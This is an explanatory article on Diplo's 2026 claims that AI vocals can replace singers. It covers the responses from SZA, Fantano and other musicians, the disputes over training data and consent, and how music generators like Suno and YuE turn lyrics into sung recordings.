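# Diplo's April 2026 remarks on AI singers and musicians who reject AI

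## What Diplo said, and where he said it

Diplo (Thomas Wesley Pentz), an American DJ and record producer, said in a podcast interview in the spring of 2026 that artificial intelligence gives him the best voice and that he no longer needs anybody to sing his songs. On 14 April he followed this with a post on X telling creative people to adapt or "give up and become an uber driver". The remarks drew praise from AI enthusiasts and considerable anger from people who care about human musicians.

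Diplo's best-known records depend on other people's singing. He worked on M.I.A.'s "Paper Planes", which reached number four in the United States in 2008. "Lean On" (2015), by his group Major Lazer with DJ Snake, features the Danish singer MØ and was for a time the most streamed song on Spotify. "Where Are Ü Now", which he made with the producer Skrillex and which Justin Bieber sings, won a Grammy. He was still producing for other singers in 2026. According to his publicists' announcement, Sacks & Co.'s *Diplo Produces BTS’ Highly Anticipated New Album Arirang* (2026), he was an executive producer of the Korean group BTS's return album and produced five of its tracks, more than anyone else on the project.

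Understanding his remarks requires some knowledge of the tools. A music generator is an AI model that turns a text description or lyrics into new audio, often a whole song with singing. Its developers train it on existing recordings. MusicRadar's *I can get the best voice from AI* connects Diplo with two generators, Suno and Udio. Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers by April 2026. An AI vocal is a sung part whose sound a model produced, either from text alone or by transforming a person's recording. A take is one recorded performance of a part, and a producer usually records several and picks the best.

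Splice, which also came up in the interview, is an older and simpler service. It is a library of short ready-made sounds, many of them loops (phrases that repeat), which subscribers can use in their own songs. Waymo operates robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver. The company began as Google's self-driving car project and was running around 3,000 robotaxis in at least 10 American cities in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

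### The interview

Diplo made the remarks in a career interview on *Behind The Wall*, Daniel Wall's podcast about the making of well-known songs and films. Wall published the interview on 22 March as episode 37, "How Diplo Became BTS & BLACKPINK's Music Producer", and the remarks made the news three weeks later. The episode runs for an hour and 36 minutes. Wall's summary covers curiosity, risk and learning from other cultures' music, but does not mention AI.

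The outlets quote Diplo slightly differently. In MusicRadar's version, he says "I can get the best voice from AI" and then "I don't need anybody to sing the song anymore". In Far Out's *Diplo says musicians are “not going to win” the fight against AI*, the second sentence is "I don't need to sing the song any more", which on its face is a much smaller claim, about his own singing. MusicRadar's wording is probably right. A MusicTech article, which survives as an EDM Dance Directory repost titled *Adapt or give up and become an Uber driver*, also has "anybody", and the accompanying remark is about singers he might record. He said some voices he had made with AI left him thinking he "couldn't even get this take out of the best singer".

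He told Wall that he would not have said this three months earlier, and that the advances since then had changed his mind. The headlines left this out. If they recorded the interview shortly before it came out, three months earlier was around the start of the year. So he was talking about the newest versions of the software, and a test that used songs from 2024 or early 2025 would not evaluate what he praised.

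It is less clear how literally Diplo meant "anybody". The BTS album was due out on 20 March, two days before the episode, and a BTS album needs BTS on it whatever a model can do. The remark makes more sense for singers whose names do not sell the record, such as session singers, who are hired by the job to perform on other people's recordings, and demo singers, who are paid to record a draft of a song that its writers can offer to artists. Wall's guest in the previous episode, Loren Allred, had done both kinds of work for years. Allred first sang "Never Enough" as a demo, and Allred's voice is also on the version in the film *The Greatest Showman*. Diplo does not distinguish between stars and hired singers in the passages that the press quoted, so this reading is a charitable guess.

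### The post of 14 April

A clip of the interview then spread on X. Far Out reports that people in the AI community applauded, others attacked him, and Diplo responded with his own post on 14 April. MusicRadar reports that he shared the comments alongside the clip, which is consistent with Far Out's account if he attached the clip that was already circulating. MusicRadar calls the post viral and Far Out calls the clip viral, but neither gives a view count.

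The line about driving comes from this post. Many readers will have thought it came from the interview, because MusicRadar's headline joins it to the "best voice" remark in one sentence. Midnight Rebels' blog post *Diplo Warns Producers To Adopt AI Or Leave The Music Industry* explicitly places the ultimatum in the conversation with Wall. The difference matters at least for the tone, because in the interview Diplo was talking about his work with a sympathetic host, while in the post he was answering people who had been insulting him.

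He wrote that creative people who would not adapt should take up driving "until everyone has a waymo". He granted that it was not "cool or classy" to talk like this, said he would not sugar-coat the future, and apologised to the purists for the bad news. Most headlines ignored his last sentence, in which he wrote that people will always be needed for their "mind and touch", since no machine will ever live with autism or bipolar disorder, as he and other artists do. X shortens long posts when a website embeds them, and the copy on MusicRadar's page breaks off just before those words, which may be one reason so few people noticed the ending.

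The argument is odd because it rests the case for human beings on two diagnoses and does not mention skill or taste. It also offers singers very little. Diplo seems to think the necessary human is the one who has the ideas, and the interview supports that reading. Midnight Rebels reports him as saying that his long study of old records lets him direct the software better than people without that background. He learned by digging through shops like A1 Records and reading sleeve credits, down to who played bass for Carole King. He also described making a batch of goth beats in Udio with a younger collaborator in five minutes. The blog needs some care, because its statement that vocalists face "immediate obsolescence" is its own gloss and is not presented as a quotation from Diplo. On this view, the software replaces the performer and the producer's knowledge becomes more valuable. As a producer,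 Diplo may be inclined to believe this, but it could still be true.

### Six claims

Diplo made six claims that evidence can support or undermine, the first four in his interview with Wall and the last two in his post on X.

1. **AI vocals beat the best singer's take.** He said this of "some voices", and the judge was the man who had made them. Neither MusicRadar nor Far Out quotes him naming a song on which such a voice appears, so nobody can simply go and listen. The fair comparison is between an AI vocal and a good human take, with listeners who do not know which is which.

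2. **99% of people want the best product made the quickest and the cheapest.** The figure is presumably a manner of speaking, and he allowed that some people do love artistry and hard work. His analogy was food: we say that we want it healthy, and then we buy what is cheap and quick. Economists call the first a stated preference, what people say they want, and the second a revealed preference, what their choices show. The analogy does not quite match the claim, though. Hardly anyone buys a cheap burger because it is the best food available. Listeners might think AI songs better than human ones, or they might think them worse and not mind, and these are different predictions.

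3. **Technology wins every time.** "It's proven every time", he told Wall, and added that people's resistance "always ages out pretty badly". His examples were Splice and, by Midnight Rebels' account, Napster. Taken literally, one counterexample would sink the claim. A weaker version, that technology usually wins, would still be enough for the advice he was giving.

4. **There is no fighting AI.** This sounds like the claim about technology over again, but it concerns what musicians can achieve by objecting now. He thought they were wasting a year, because everybody else would use the software and not care what they thought. A technology can spread everywhere and still do so on terms that its opponents won, in which case the fight was worth having.

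5. **Those who will not adapt should drive for Uber, until robotaxis take that job too.** Here a taunt carries two factual assumptions. One is that driving is a realistic fallback for a musician who loses work, and the other is that the fallback will not last. If both hold, his advice is only good for a few years, as he more or less admits.

6. **A human mind remains necessary.** He did not say whose mind, or how many of them. One producer at a keyboard would satisfy the sentence, and so would an industry that employs as many people as it does now.

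The first and last of these statements can both be true, so calling Diplo inconsistent for praising AI singers in March and human minds in April is a little unfair. They would be hard to reconcile only if singing were also a matter of "mind and touch", as many singers believe.

### His earlier dealings with AI

Diplo had praised AI before. In February 2023 he gave a eulogy at the Greek Theatre in Los Angeles for P-22, a mountain lion that had become a local celebrity, and he told The Information that ChatGPT had helped him write it. A man in the audience had suggested that he run for office on the strength of the speech. "I couldn't have written it better than ChatGPT", Diplo said, but he admitted that he does not often write funeral eulogies. His opinion of AI vocals deserves more weight, because judging vocal takes is a major part of his job.

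On 13 February 2026, five days after Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, Diplo posted a video of himself dressed as one of the dancing bushes from the performance. The radio station WVOK reported that the clip appears to be AI-generated. His costume does not match the taller, spikier ones in the show, the rest of the set is missing, and the stadium has a roof, unlike the real one in Santa Clara. The video was a joke, and he really was at the game. It shows little about his views on AI beyond his ease with the tools.

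His investment in an AI company is a more serious matter, because it gives him a reason to promote the technology. The MusicTech article that EDM Dance Directory reposted says that he had invested in Aaru "just last month", which would be March 2026, the month of the interview. It gives no amount. *A Step Towards Predicting the Future* (Bartlett, Wiener and Jomaa, 2026), in which the venture capital firm Redpoint announced that it was leading an $80 million investment round in Aaru, does not mention him. The report of his stake therefore rests on one trade article, which is thin evidence, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

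Aaru builds artificial populations out of AI agents and uses them to predict how real people would respond to a price, an advertisement or a policy. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it simulated nearly 2 million voters for New York's mayoral primary, using data such as card purchases and food-delivery orders, and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. Redpoint's case for the business is that surveys mislead because people often don't do what they say they will. Diplo made the same point in his remark about healthy food, so the investment matches his view of consumers. But Aaru is not a music company, so the investment gives him no obvious profit when a producer replaces a singer with an AI model.

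Whether Diplo has a stake in a music generator is disputed. Kaloi reported in *SZA Torches 'Disgusting' AI Music* (2026) that the American singer SZA accused him in June 2026 of trying to train AI models on leading Black artists.

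## How other musicians answered

SZA and Anthony Fantano, who reviews records on YouTube as The Needle Drop, both answered Diplo by name. Most of the other musicians whom journalists have presented as his opponents were talking about AI in general or about Suno, and several spoke before he did. New Hit Singles' *Billy Corgan and Diplo Clash Over AI in Music* presents Corgan, of the Smashing Pumpkins, as Diplo's opponent. But Corgan made his remarks on a different podcast, *And the Writer Is…*, and nothing in the article suggests that he had Diplo in mind.

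The critics are all angry, but they also disagree with one another. Some would have much less to complain about if Suno asked permission and paid for the recordings it trains on, while others would object just as much.

### The pleasure of making music

In The Needle Drop's *This guy is a f****** idiot*, Fantano mainly argued that many artists enjoy making things, and that this is part of what draws them to the career. They lose that if AI does the making. He thought it absurd to tell these artists to give up their passion and drive a car because they don't want to use the software.

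This is quite a good reply to "adapt or give up", because someone who records songs for pleasure loses nothing by ignoring Suno. It is a weaker reply to what Diplo said about the market, because listeners don't pay singers for enjoying the session. If listeners can't hear the difference between a human singer and an AI one, or don't mind it, a singer who enjoys recording may still lose income.

Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, said in January 2025 that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music, because it takes a lot of time and practice to master an instrument or production software. Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans* reports that he later regretted the remark and wished he "had chosen different words". Shulman may well have been right about beginners, but Diplo's advice was aimed at professionals,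 who have already put in that practice.

Corgan might agree with part of Shulman's description but draw the opposite conclusion. He thinks doubt and the search for inspiration are essential to writing a song, so software that spares him that struggle makes the song worse. He "patently" refuses to use AI in his music and calls it "a deal with the devil". He warned that musicians who feed their work into these systems are "asking to be eradicated".

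Corgan and Diplo both believe that the software can replace musicians, but they disagree about whether to use it. Corgan's refusal keeps AI out of his own songs but doesn't stop other people from using it, which was Diplo's reason for calling resistance a waste of time. For the refusal to change anything beyond Corgan's own records, a great many musicians would have to join him, or listeners would have to care whether music is made with AI.

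### Lived experience

Another common objection is that a machine has not lived. Vernon Reid, the guitarist of Living Colour, raised it well before Diplo's interview, after the *Rolling Stone* writer Brian Hiatt sent him a Delta blues song made with Suno. *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025), an NPR essay published by Michigan Public, quotes his response. Reid wrote that an old dystopian ideal of separating "despised humanity from its creative output" was now "at hand", and described the blues as a product of "historical human drama".

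Reid's objection is that this music belongs to a history of suffering, and it holds however good the recording sounds. He was not saying that the imitation had failed, and a failed imitation would have been less to fear. But his objection depends on a view of what music is for, and a listener who only wants a pleasant song has no particular reason to share it.

Diplo accepts a version of this argument. He ended his post by saying that AI will never suffer as he and other artists do. But he and Reid seem to disagree about whose experience the music needs. Reid holds that the blues can't be separated from the people whose history produced it, while Diplo apparently thinks a producer with a troubled mind and good taste is enough, even without a human singer.

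### Musicians on Diplo's side

A year before Diplo talked about doing without a singer on a song, Timbaland, who produced Missy Elliott and Aaliyah, was already trying to do without the human star. In 2025 Stage Zero, a company he co-founded, announced an AI "artist" called TaTa, whose music would come from Suno. Timbaland uploads his own demos, Suno turns them into versions in other styles, and people write the lyrics afterwards.

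His reasons were partly personal. He said in March 2025 that he had thought his career was over because something about his drums no longer worked for a younger generation. He described Suno as a gift from God. Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime engineer, pleaded with him on Instagram, telling him his voice was "way too important to do anything like this".

Timbaland was enthusiastic about AI but less consistent about permission. Days after the announcement, people noticed a TikTok demonstration in which he had put a beat by K Fresh Music through Suno without asking its maker, and got back something very close to the original. Yet he asked Hiatt not to publish the prompts he was using because he feared copyright might not protect them.

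Will.i.am has invested in AI companies too, according to Variety's *SZA Slams ‘Disgusting’ Artists Using AI*. Other producers oppose AI, even though an AI vocal threatens the singer's job first. Jack Antonoff called people who make music with AI "godless whores" in May 2026, and Kenny Beats has been about as hostile to Suno as anyone.

### The insult and the money

Fantano also complained that the post insulted people who drive for a living. It did, since the taunt depends on the idea that driving is a job for people who fail. This is a fair criticism of Diplo's manners, but it doesn't affect whether he is right about the software. Fantano suggested that Diplo drive instead and give his studio, equipment and money to a driver who wants to make music by hand.

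He added that Diplo talks like this partly because he has invested in AI. Diplo's reported stake in Aaru partly supports this, but Aaru has no music software to promote. A financial motive is a reason to check someone's claims, but it doesn't make them false. SZA alleged that Diplo has a stake in Suno, which would matter much more.

### SZA's allegation and Diplo's denial

SZA had been worried about AI before Diplo's remarks made the news. The Source's *SZA Speaks Out on Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Negative Impact* (2026) reported on 9 March that she had told *i-D* magazine she felt "at war because of AI". At the time, she was objecting to AI-generated covers circulating online, which she thought disproportionately harmed Black artists.

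On 20 June SZA posted on two Instagram accounts. On the main one she wrote that she had checked and found that music AI had trained on 238 of her songs, and that she was certain some were unreleased. Stereogum's *SZA Warns AI Is Exploiting Black Artists, Calls Out Diplo* (2026) quotes the posts at length. She explained that she had been set off by a post from her niece VANS, a musician in her twenties who taught herself to play, produce and write. SZA wrote that someone had also stolen VANS's songs, including one VANS had teased but not yet released.

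She wrote on her private account that Diplo "has equity in suno" and was trying to train it on the best Black writers and producers. She said that Black people are 13% of the American population and influence the whole world with their sound, but have no legal protection and are the easiest to steal from. She told them not to give away their "vibranium", the precious metal that the fictional African nation of Wakanda guards in Marvel's *Black Panther*.

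Diplo denied owning any of Suno. According to *SZA condemns AI music training after finding 238 of her tracks* (Wieduwilt, 2026), he told *Rolling Stone* that he is "definitely not" an equity investor and that "the villain isn't the tech". No known public document supports SZA's allegation that he invested in Suno. Stereogum's writers looked for one and found none, and SZA did not explain in her posts what she based it on.

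Shulman said in June that some of the industry's best artists, producers and songwriters had contributed to Suno's $400 million investment round, but the company's representatives declined to name the artists. Diplo could be among them, so some doubt remains, but no documented evidence shows that he is. Given that and the flat denial, the charge is unsupported, and people should probably stop repeating it as fact.

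The other half of the accusation is harder to judge because Suno builds its own models, so it isn't clear what it would mean for Diplo to train Suno on anybody. SZA may have heard that he was encouraging writers to contribute their work, which would fit her plea not to give it away, but this is a guess. Diplo doesn't answer this part directly in the remarks that Wieduwilt relays. He did say that AI models had already trained on more than 500 of his own songs, so he does not see himself as outside the process. He does not appear to have said anything more in public since June.

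SZA also wrote that she had not heard "a white AI song yet". This is wrong if taken as a description of what the software produces. The Atlantic's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* discusses Suno tracks that closely resemble songs by Ed Sheeran and Bill Haley, as well as songs by Michael Jackson, Chuck Berry and B. B. King.

Her underlying point, that the imitation falls most heavily on Black music, is more plausible. CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* (2026) supports it, noting that reporters who marvel at the "soul" in AI music often go on to play a track that obviously mimics Black artists. In 2022, Capitol Records signed FN Meka, a virtual rapper, and dropped it less than two weeks later, after accusations of digital blackface. These are anecdotes, and a count of the styles people generate would be much better evidence.

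### What The Atlantic's search tool shows

SZA's figure of 238 came from a search tool that The Atlantic published six days before her posts. Alex Reisner, who investigates AI training data for the magazine, went through developers' research papers and data-sharing sites and found four large datasets of songs. Anyone can type an artist's name into the tool to see which of their tracks appear in the datasets.

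Some reports put the total at 12 million recordings and others at 21 million, but both numbers come from the same investigation. The 21 million figure is for the whole collection, and the 12 million figure is for its largest dataset, which would take 91 years to play. The next largest lists 9 million tracks, and the two small ones list more than 100,000 each. Some songs appear in more than one dataset, as "You Get What You Give" by the New Radicals does in two, so neither total is a count of different songs.

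LAION, a German nonprofit that builds datasets, assembled the largest of the four datasets from music on YouTube. Three of the four contain links to YouTube or Spotify but no audio, so developers have to download the music themselves, typically with automated tools that violate those sites' terms of service. The fourth, a collection from the Free Music Archive, includes the audio files.

A song's presence in one of these datasets shows that developers could easily find it, not that Suno trained on it. The Atlantic established that Google and Stability had used material from the Free Music Archive collection, but does not know who has used the other three. When the magazine released an earlier, similar tool for YouTube videos, it warned users that AI companies might have omitted some of the videos listed, as quoted in beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative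 AI* (2025). SZA's 238 results could also include duplicates.

Much of the coverage did not make this distinction. Catlin (2026), in *Hip-Hop Producer Kenny Beats Challenges AI Music CEO to a Fight*, wrote that SZA had learned that Suno used 238 of her songs. She could not have learned that by searching these datasets, and she had attributed the training to "music Ai", not to any one company.

Still, Suno very probably did train on SZA's music. The best evidence is a 2024 court filing in which the company acknowledged training on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" accessible on the open internet, amounting to tens of millions of recordings. A singer as popular as SZA is unlikely to be missing from them.

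More detail came out in July 2026, when a hacker gave Suno's source code to the news site 404 Media. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024. According to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, one file recorded 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. Another listed Suno's datasets by length, including 113,879 hours from YouTube Music, 62,117 from the stock music library Pond5 and 12,287 from the streaming service Deezer. The listed sets total about 380,000 hours, or some 44 years, if none overlap. Tens of millions of full-length songs would last far longer, so the code probably covers only part of what Suno used. It gives no figure for SZA, whose complaint against Suno is probably sound, although the number 238 does not measure it.

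### Consent, pay and quality

Suno did not respond to SZA directly. A spokesperson pointed reporters to a LinkedIn post that Jack Brody, the chief product officer, had written the week before. Brody wrote that Suno does not use artist names as training metadata, the descriptive labels attached to recordings. The company wants to avoid teaching its models to associate a name with a sound. Suno's blog post *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* makes the same statement.

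Brody also addressed whether a model can reproduce the recordings it trained on. Variety summarised his answer as saying it cannot. TheWrap printed weaker wording, in which he said "no, that should not happen" and described training strategies "intended to reduce the risk" of unauthorised copies.

The caution was sensible, because the major labels had given dozens of examples of close resemblance in their lawsuit against Suno. The prompt for one track, called "Thriller", did not name Michael Jackson but contained "thriller", "motown", "king of pop" and "falsetto". If a description can produce such a close resemblance, leaving names out of the metadata does little to prevent it. The labels first sued in 2024, so newer versions may be better at avoiding this.

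Brody's reply is mostly about the software's output, whereas SZA was objecting to the use of musicians' recordings to build it. Even if Suno never produced a note resembling her voice, it would still have built a product from recordings by her, and by far poorer musicians, without asking or paying them. Her objection would also stand if Diplo were right that AI gives him the best voice. It would even be stronger, because the better the AI vocal is, the more valuable the recordings that made it possible are, and the better the claim of the people on them to a share.

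Suno argues that its training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. In everyday terms, the defence is that musicians have always learned from other people's records without permission. Diplo did too, though he presumably paid for the records he found in shops. Michigan Public's essay accepts that much human work is derivative but argues that people learn and grow in a way that models can't. Scale seems a more useful distinction. A teenager who grows up on SZA's albums becomes one more singer, while a music generator trained on them can supply vocals to millions of people at once, including producers who might otherwise have hired someone.

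Consent would not settle every objection, however. The composer Holly Herndon trained a model on her own voice, which wronged nobody. A music generator trained only on licensed recordings would remove the complaint about theft, but Diplo could still use it instead of hiring a session singer. Fantano and Corgan would presumably dislike it as much as current generators. A record label's permission is also not the same as a musician's. Paste's *Artists speak out against their catalogs being used to train AI* (2026) reported that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner in June over their deals with Suno and Udio.

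Around the start of September, the dispute over permission extended from recordings to identities when the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians filed a class action accusing Suno of exploiting artists' identities without their consent. Suno said the claims had no merit, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

Kenny Beats (Kenneth Blume), who has worked with SZA, has made both kinds of objection. In June he accused Suno's staff of "stealing from countless struggling musicians". In an interview with Fantano that Catlin covered on 1 December, he invited everyone who works there to fight him in New York. He singled out Shulman, who he claimed had said that no one has fun making music. Shulman actually said that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music, and he has said he regrets how he put it.

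## How software produces a sung vocal

Whether Diplo can do without a singer depends on how he makes the vocal. Producers can make a vocal with software in three ways, one of which still requires a person to sing.

Music generators such as Suno and Udio are best known for generating whole songs. This is the closest match to what Diplo described, because nobody has to sing or write any music.

In voice conversion, someone records a guide vocal, and the software changes the sound of the voice while keeping the melody, words and timing. A typical system extracts the speech sounds and the rise and fall of the pitch, discards most of what identifies the singer, and rebuilds the audio with another voice's tone. Someone still has to sing the guide, but a producer who can hold a tune can do it, so a hired singer may lose the job. Voice conversion is starting to merge with whole-song generation, and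 *Towards Unified Song Generation and Singing Voice Conversion with Accompaniment Co-Generation* (2026) puts both in one system.

In singing synthesis, the user assigns syllables to the notes of a written melody, and the software produces the voice, usually without backing. Developers train these systems on small collections of recordings with detailed labels. *SongSong* (2026), which sets classical Chinese lyrics to music, compares three such collections, each between 5 and 30 hours long. All three have labels for speech sounds, and two also have labels for pitch. By contrast, the developers of the open song generator YuE collected 650,000 hours of music from the internet. According to *YuE* (2025), only about a tenth had usable lyrics.

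### From lyrics to a recording

Suno and Udio have not published their full designs. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) lists both under undisclosed architectures. Open models are the best guide to how the two might work, because their developers publish papers and often the models themselves. Suno may use some different methods, but probably not entirely different ones, since every basic method in the tutorial's comparison dates from 2023 or earlier.

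A recording of the usual quality stores 48,000 measurements per second for each channel, far too many to predict one by one over a four-minute song, so a network called an encoder first compresses it into a much shorter description. The description can consist of tokens (entries from a fixed list) or latent vectors (short lists of real numbers). MusicGen, an open generator of instrumental music, uses 50 time steps per second with four tokens each, or 200 tokens per second. The first token in each step gives a rough version of the sound, and each later token corrects some of the remaining error.

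A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, can then predict the tokens in order. If xₜ is the token at step t, the model learns

p(song | lyrics) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | all earlier tokens, lyrics).

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same lyrics produce a different song each time.

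Other models start from noise and refine it. In the version called flow matching, training blends the latent vectors z of a real song with random noise ε of the same size, as (1 − t)z + tε, where t runs from 0 (pure music) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the music to the noise. To make a new song, the software starts with pure noise and moves in the opposite direction in small steps, updating the whole song at each step. A decoder then turns the resulting latent vectors into a waveform. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of steps from 50 to 8, and its model produces a four-minute track in about a second on an A100, a data-centre chip.

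Many recent systems combine the two methods, using a language model for the plan and noise refinement for the sound. The clearest example is YuE's successor, described in *YuE2* (2026). The model first writes a score containing the melody, chords, key and tempo in a text notation that musicians can read. It then predicts 25 tokens per second that carry the words and musical content, and finally generates the acoustic detail. The researchers tested the value of the score by turning off that step in the same model. Experts modestly preferred songs made with a score, choosing them in 49.3% of comparisons and those made without one in 34.6%.

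### Keeping the words, tune and backing together

Software that generates a song has to produce the right words in the right order, to a tune with chords that suit it, for several minutes. Singing also stretches and distorts speech sounds, so speech recordings are imperfect training data. YuE's developers needed some speech in the training data to make the model follow lyrics at all, but too much pushed the output towards rap.

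The backing can also make the words harder to recognize when a song is converted into tokens, before the model is trained on it. YuE's developers converted 1,000 tracks into tokens and back again, and compared how many words speech-recognition software got wrong before and after. Errors increased most for metal, followed by pop and hip-hop, and increased less for vocals without their backing than for full mixes. YuE therefore predicts two tokens for each moment, one for the voice and one for the backing. Each prediction depends on the earlier tokens from both tracks, which helps them stay in time.

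Using two tokens per moment doubles the length of the sequence. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LeVo 2* that separate tokens also weaken the planning of the whole song, while a single mixed token coordinates voice and band but blurs the detail of both. In their system, one language model predicts mixed tokens as a plan, and a smaller one uses that plan to predict separate vocal and backing tokens. *LeVo* (2025) describes using separation software to split finished songs into vocal and backing tracks for training.

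When YuE's developers put all of a song's lyrics at the start, the lyrics began to lose their influence after about 3,000 tokens and had none beyond 6,000, which with separate tracks is roughly 30 seconds and a minute of music. So they divided each song into sections, 14 on average, and placed each section's lyrics directly before its audio. For models that refine a whole song at once, the difficulty is working out where each syllable falls. *DiffRhythm 2* (2025) generates the song in blocks, each depending on the blocks before it, and so learns to align lyrics with audio without timing labels.

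These methods now work fairly well. The YuE2 researchers ran speech recognition on 192 songs from each system, keeping the clearer of two attempts at each song, and measured the share of speech sounds that were wrong. The error rate was 36% for the original YuE, 8.4% for YuE2, and 5.8% (v4.5), 8.1% (v5), 6.0% (v5.5) and 7.6% (v6) for Suno. Some of these errors come from the speech recognition, not the singing. Still, Suno's diction has not improved steadily across versions.

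### What changed around the time of the interview

Suno had been moving towards professional users since 25 September 2025, when it launched Studio, an editing program for subscribers to its most expensive plan (Suno, 2025). Studio can generate a vocal or drum part to fit existing audio, and it can export stems, which are separate audio tracks for the parts of a song, such as the vocal. aicentral, in *suno studio now in beta*, noted that replacing part of a vocal did not appear to be easy in the first version. TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio the new platform that mixes AI music generation* judged it good for touching up songs but not for composing them.

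On 6 February 2026, Suno added a tool that removes reverb and other effects from a vocal so that producers can apply their own. It also added markers for shifting the timing of a clip (Suno, 2026). Both features matter to producers who want to put a generated voice into their own tracks.

Suno released Voices, the feature that lets subscribers use their own voice, on 26 March with its v5.5 model, four days after Wall published the interview. Unless Suno gave Diplo early access, he was talking about v5 or an older model, although MusicRadar mentions Voices in the same article as his remarks. Gong and colleagues were already comparing their own model with v5 in February, so the improvement Diplo noticed over three months may have been partly in the editing tools or in his own skill with them. Better diction is an unlikely explanation, since v5 had the highest error rate of the Suno versions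 in the YuE2 test.

Udio is a less likely source for a vocal on a finished record. When it settled with Universal Music Group in October 2025, the two companies announced that songs made with Udio's existing product would stay inside a "walled garden". Radio X, citing a source close to the deal, reported that users could not export their songs for the time being. Diplo could still have made his goth beats on Udio after that date, but he could not simply have downloaded them. Suno kept downloads in its deal with Warner, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*.

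Shulman (2026) explains in *Suno v5.5* that a subscriber using Voices records or uploads some singing and then speaks a random phrase, which Suno matches against the singing to check that both come from the same person. Only that subscriber can use the voice. Suno has not explained the technique, but it seems closer to generating a whole song in the user's vocal tone than to voice conversion, because the user does not have to perform the song. In *What's New in v5.5*, Suno tells singers that they can demo new songs without setting up a microphone. This could let demo singers complete more songs in a day, or lead songwriters to stop hiring them. The same release introduced custom models, which need at least six of the user's own tracks, according to Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026).

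The tools have improved considerably since Diplo spoke. Google released Lyria 3.5 in July, promising more expressive vocals and better pronunciation (Google, 2026). In August, Suno released Studio 2.0, which accepts MIDI, the standard digital format for notes, as a prompt for new audio. On 9 September, Shulman (2026) announced in *Introducing v6* that users could change one section of a song with an ordinary sentence, or replace a single word and leave the rest intact. Suno also said it would retire its older models, so nobody can now repeat Diplo's experiment with the version he used.

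### From a written verse to a dance track

Suppose a producer has written an eight-line verse and wants a woman's voice singing it over a house beat. With Suno's tools as of late 2026, the work would go roughly as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What the producer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Can suggest lyrics and style words | The words, tempo, mood and kind of voice |
| Generation | Produces the tune, phrasing, voice and backing, two songs per request | How many attempts to make, and when to change the brief |
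| Choice | Nothing necessary | Which take is worth keeping |
| Extraction | Separates the vocal and removes its effects | Whether the stem is clean enough to use |
| Repair | Regenerates a word or a section | Which faults matter and which add character |
| Arrangement | Shifts the timing to fit the beat, and can generate extra parts | Which phrases to repeat, where the voice enters, when the drums stop |
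| Release | Nothing necessary | Whether the record is finished |

The word "take" is a little misleading here. A singer's takes normally share a melody, so a producer can join the best lines from each. Two songs generated from the same lyrics will usually have different tunes, and perhaps different keys, so a line from one will not fit into the other. The producer can reduce this problem by supplying the melody as MIDI. Suno's Remaster function, which Contrary Research describes as making subtle variations of a clip, is closer to asking a singer for another take.

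The best of many takes can be far better than a typical one. If the quality of takes followed a bell curve, the best of eight would average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of forty about 2.2. Few singers will record a verse forty times, but a generator produces forty versions in minutes. So Diplo may be right that "some voices" beat anything he could get from a singer, even if the average AI vocal is worse than the average professional take. Suno has, however, capped the number of songs subscribers can download each month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*.

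### Directing a singer and directing a model

Suppose the producer likes the take but wants the last line softer and slightly behind the beat. The timing is easy to change with Studio's markers, which can move a syllable by an exact amount. That is finer control than anyone has over a singer. Softness is harder, because a quiet voice has a different tone from a loud voice at low volume. The producer has to ask for a new version of the line and hope it comes back softer in the right way. A good singer would understand the request at once and would probably keep the rest of the performance much the same.

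Open models have a similar limitation. When a YuE2 user changes a note in the score, the model largely preserves the rest of the composition. But the score does not specify breath or tone of voice, so the model generates a new performance of the entire song. A producer who corrects a chord may therefore lose a catch in the voice that they wanted to keep.

Suno's Henry Phipps, who manages Studio, admitted he had not heard the vocal model recreate the unique imperfections of a real human performance, according to the review reposted as TechYes' *Suno ai music generator v5 review*. He was referring to v5, the model Diplo had probably been using. In August, Phipps (2026) wrote in *Introducing Studio 2.0* that text prompts are good for inspiration but "no substitute" for playing a part or recording one with a microphone.

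Voice conversion solves much of the problem, because the producer can sing the line with exactly the phrasing he wants and change only the voice. But a producer who wants full control over the delivery still has to sing the song himself or find someone who can, and a session singer will often sing it better than he does.

Singers may also contribute things nobody asked for, such as objecting to a clumsy line or trying a better tune. Suno's v6-wild model is meant for people who want surprises, and Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* quotes the company calling it "a brainstorming partner". It can generate ideas that the producer would not have had, but it won't object to a clumsy line.

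### Do old records make better prompts?

Diplo believes his years of studying records let him direct the software better than other people can. *Music Circuit* (2026) offers some technical support for this, noting that the style words in a YuE2 prompt can affect the score, the musical tokens and the final sound. A well-chosen description can therefore change the melody and harmony as well as the tone of the voice, and someone who knows more style words has more to choose from.

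The words in a prompt only help if they resemble the descriptions used in training. For ACE-Step 1.5, software wrote descriptions of 27 million samples, covering more than 2,000 styles. A model trained this way can probably follow "dry, close vocal over a muted electric bass," but probably not the name of Carole King's bass player. Suno says it keeps artist names out of its training labels. Diplo therefore has to turn his knowledge into a description of the sound, which a younger producer could learn to write or copy from him.

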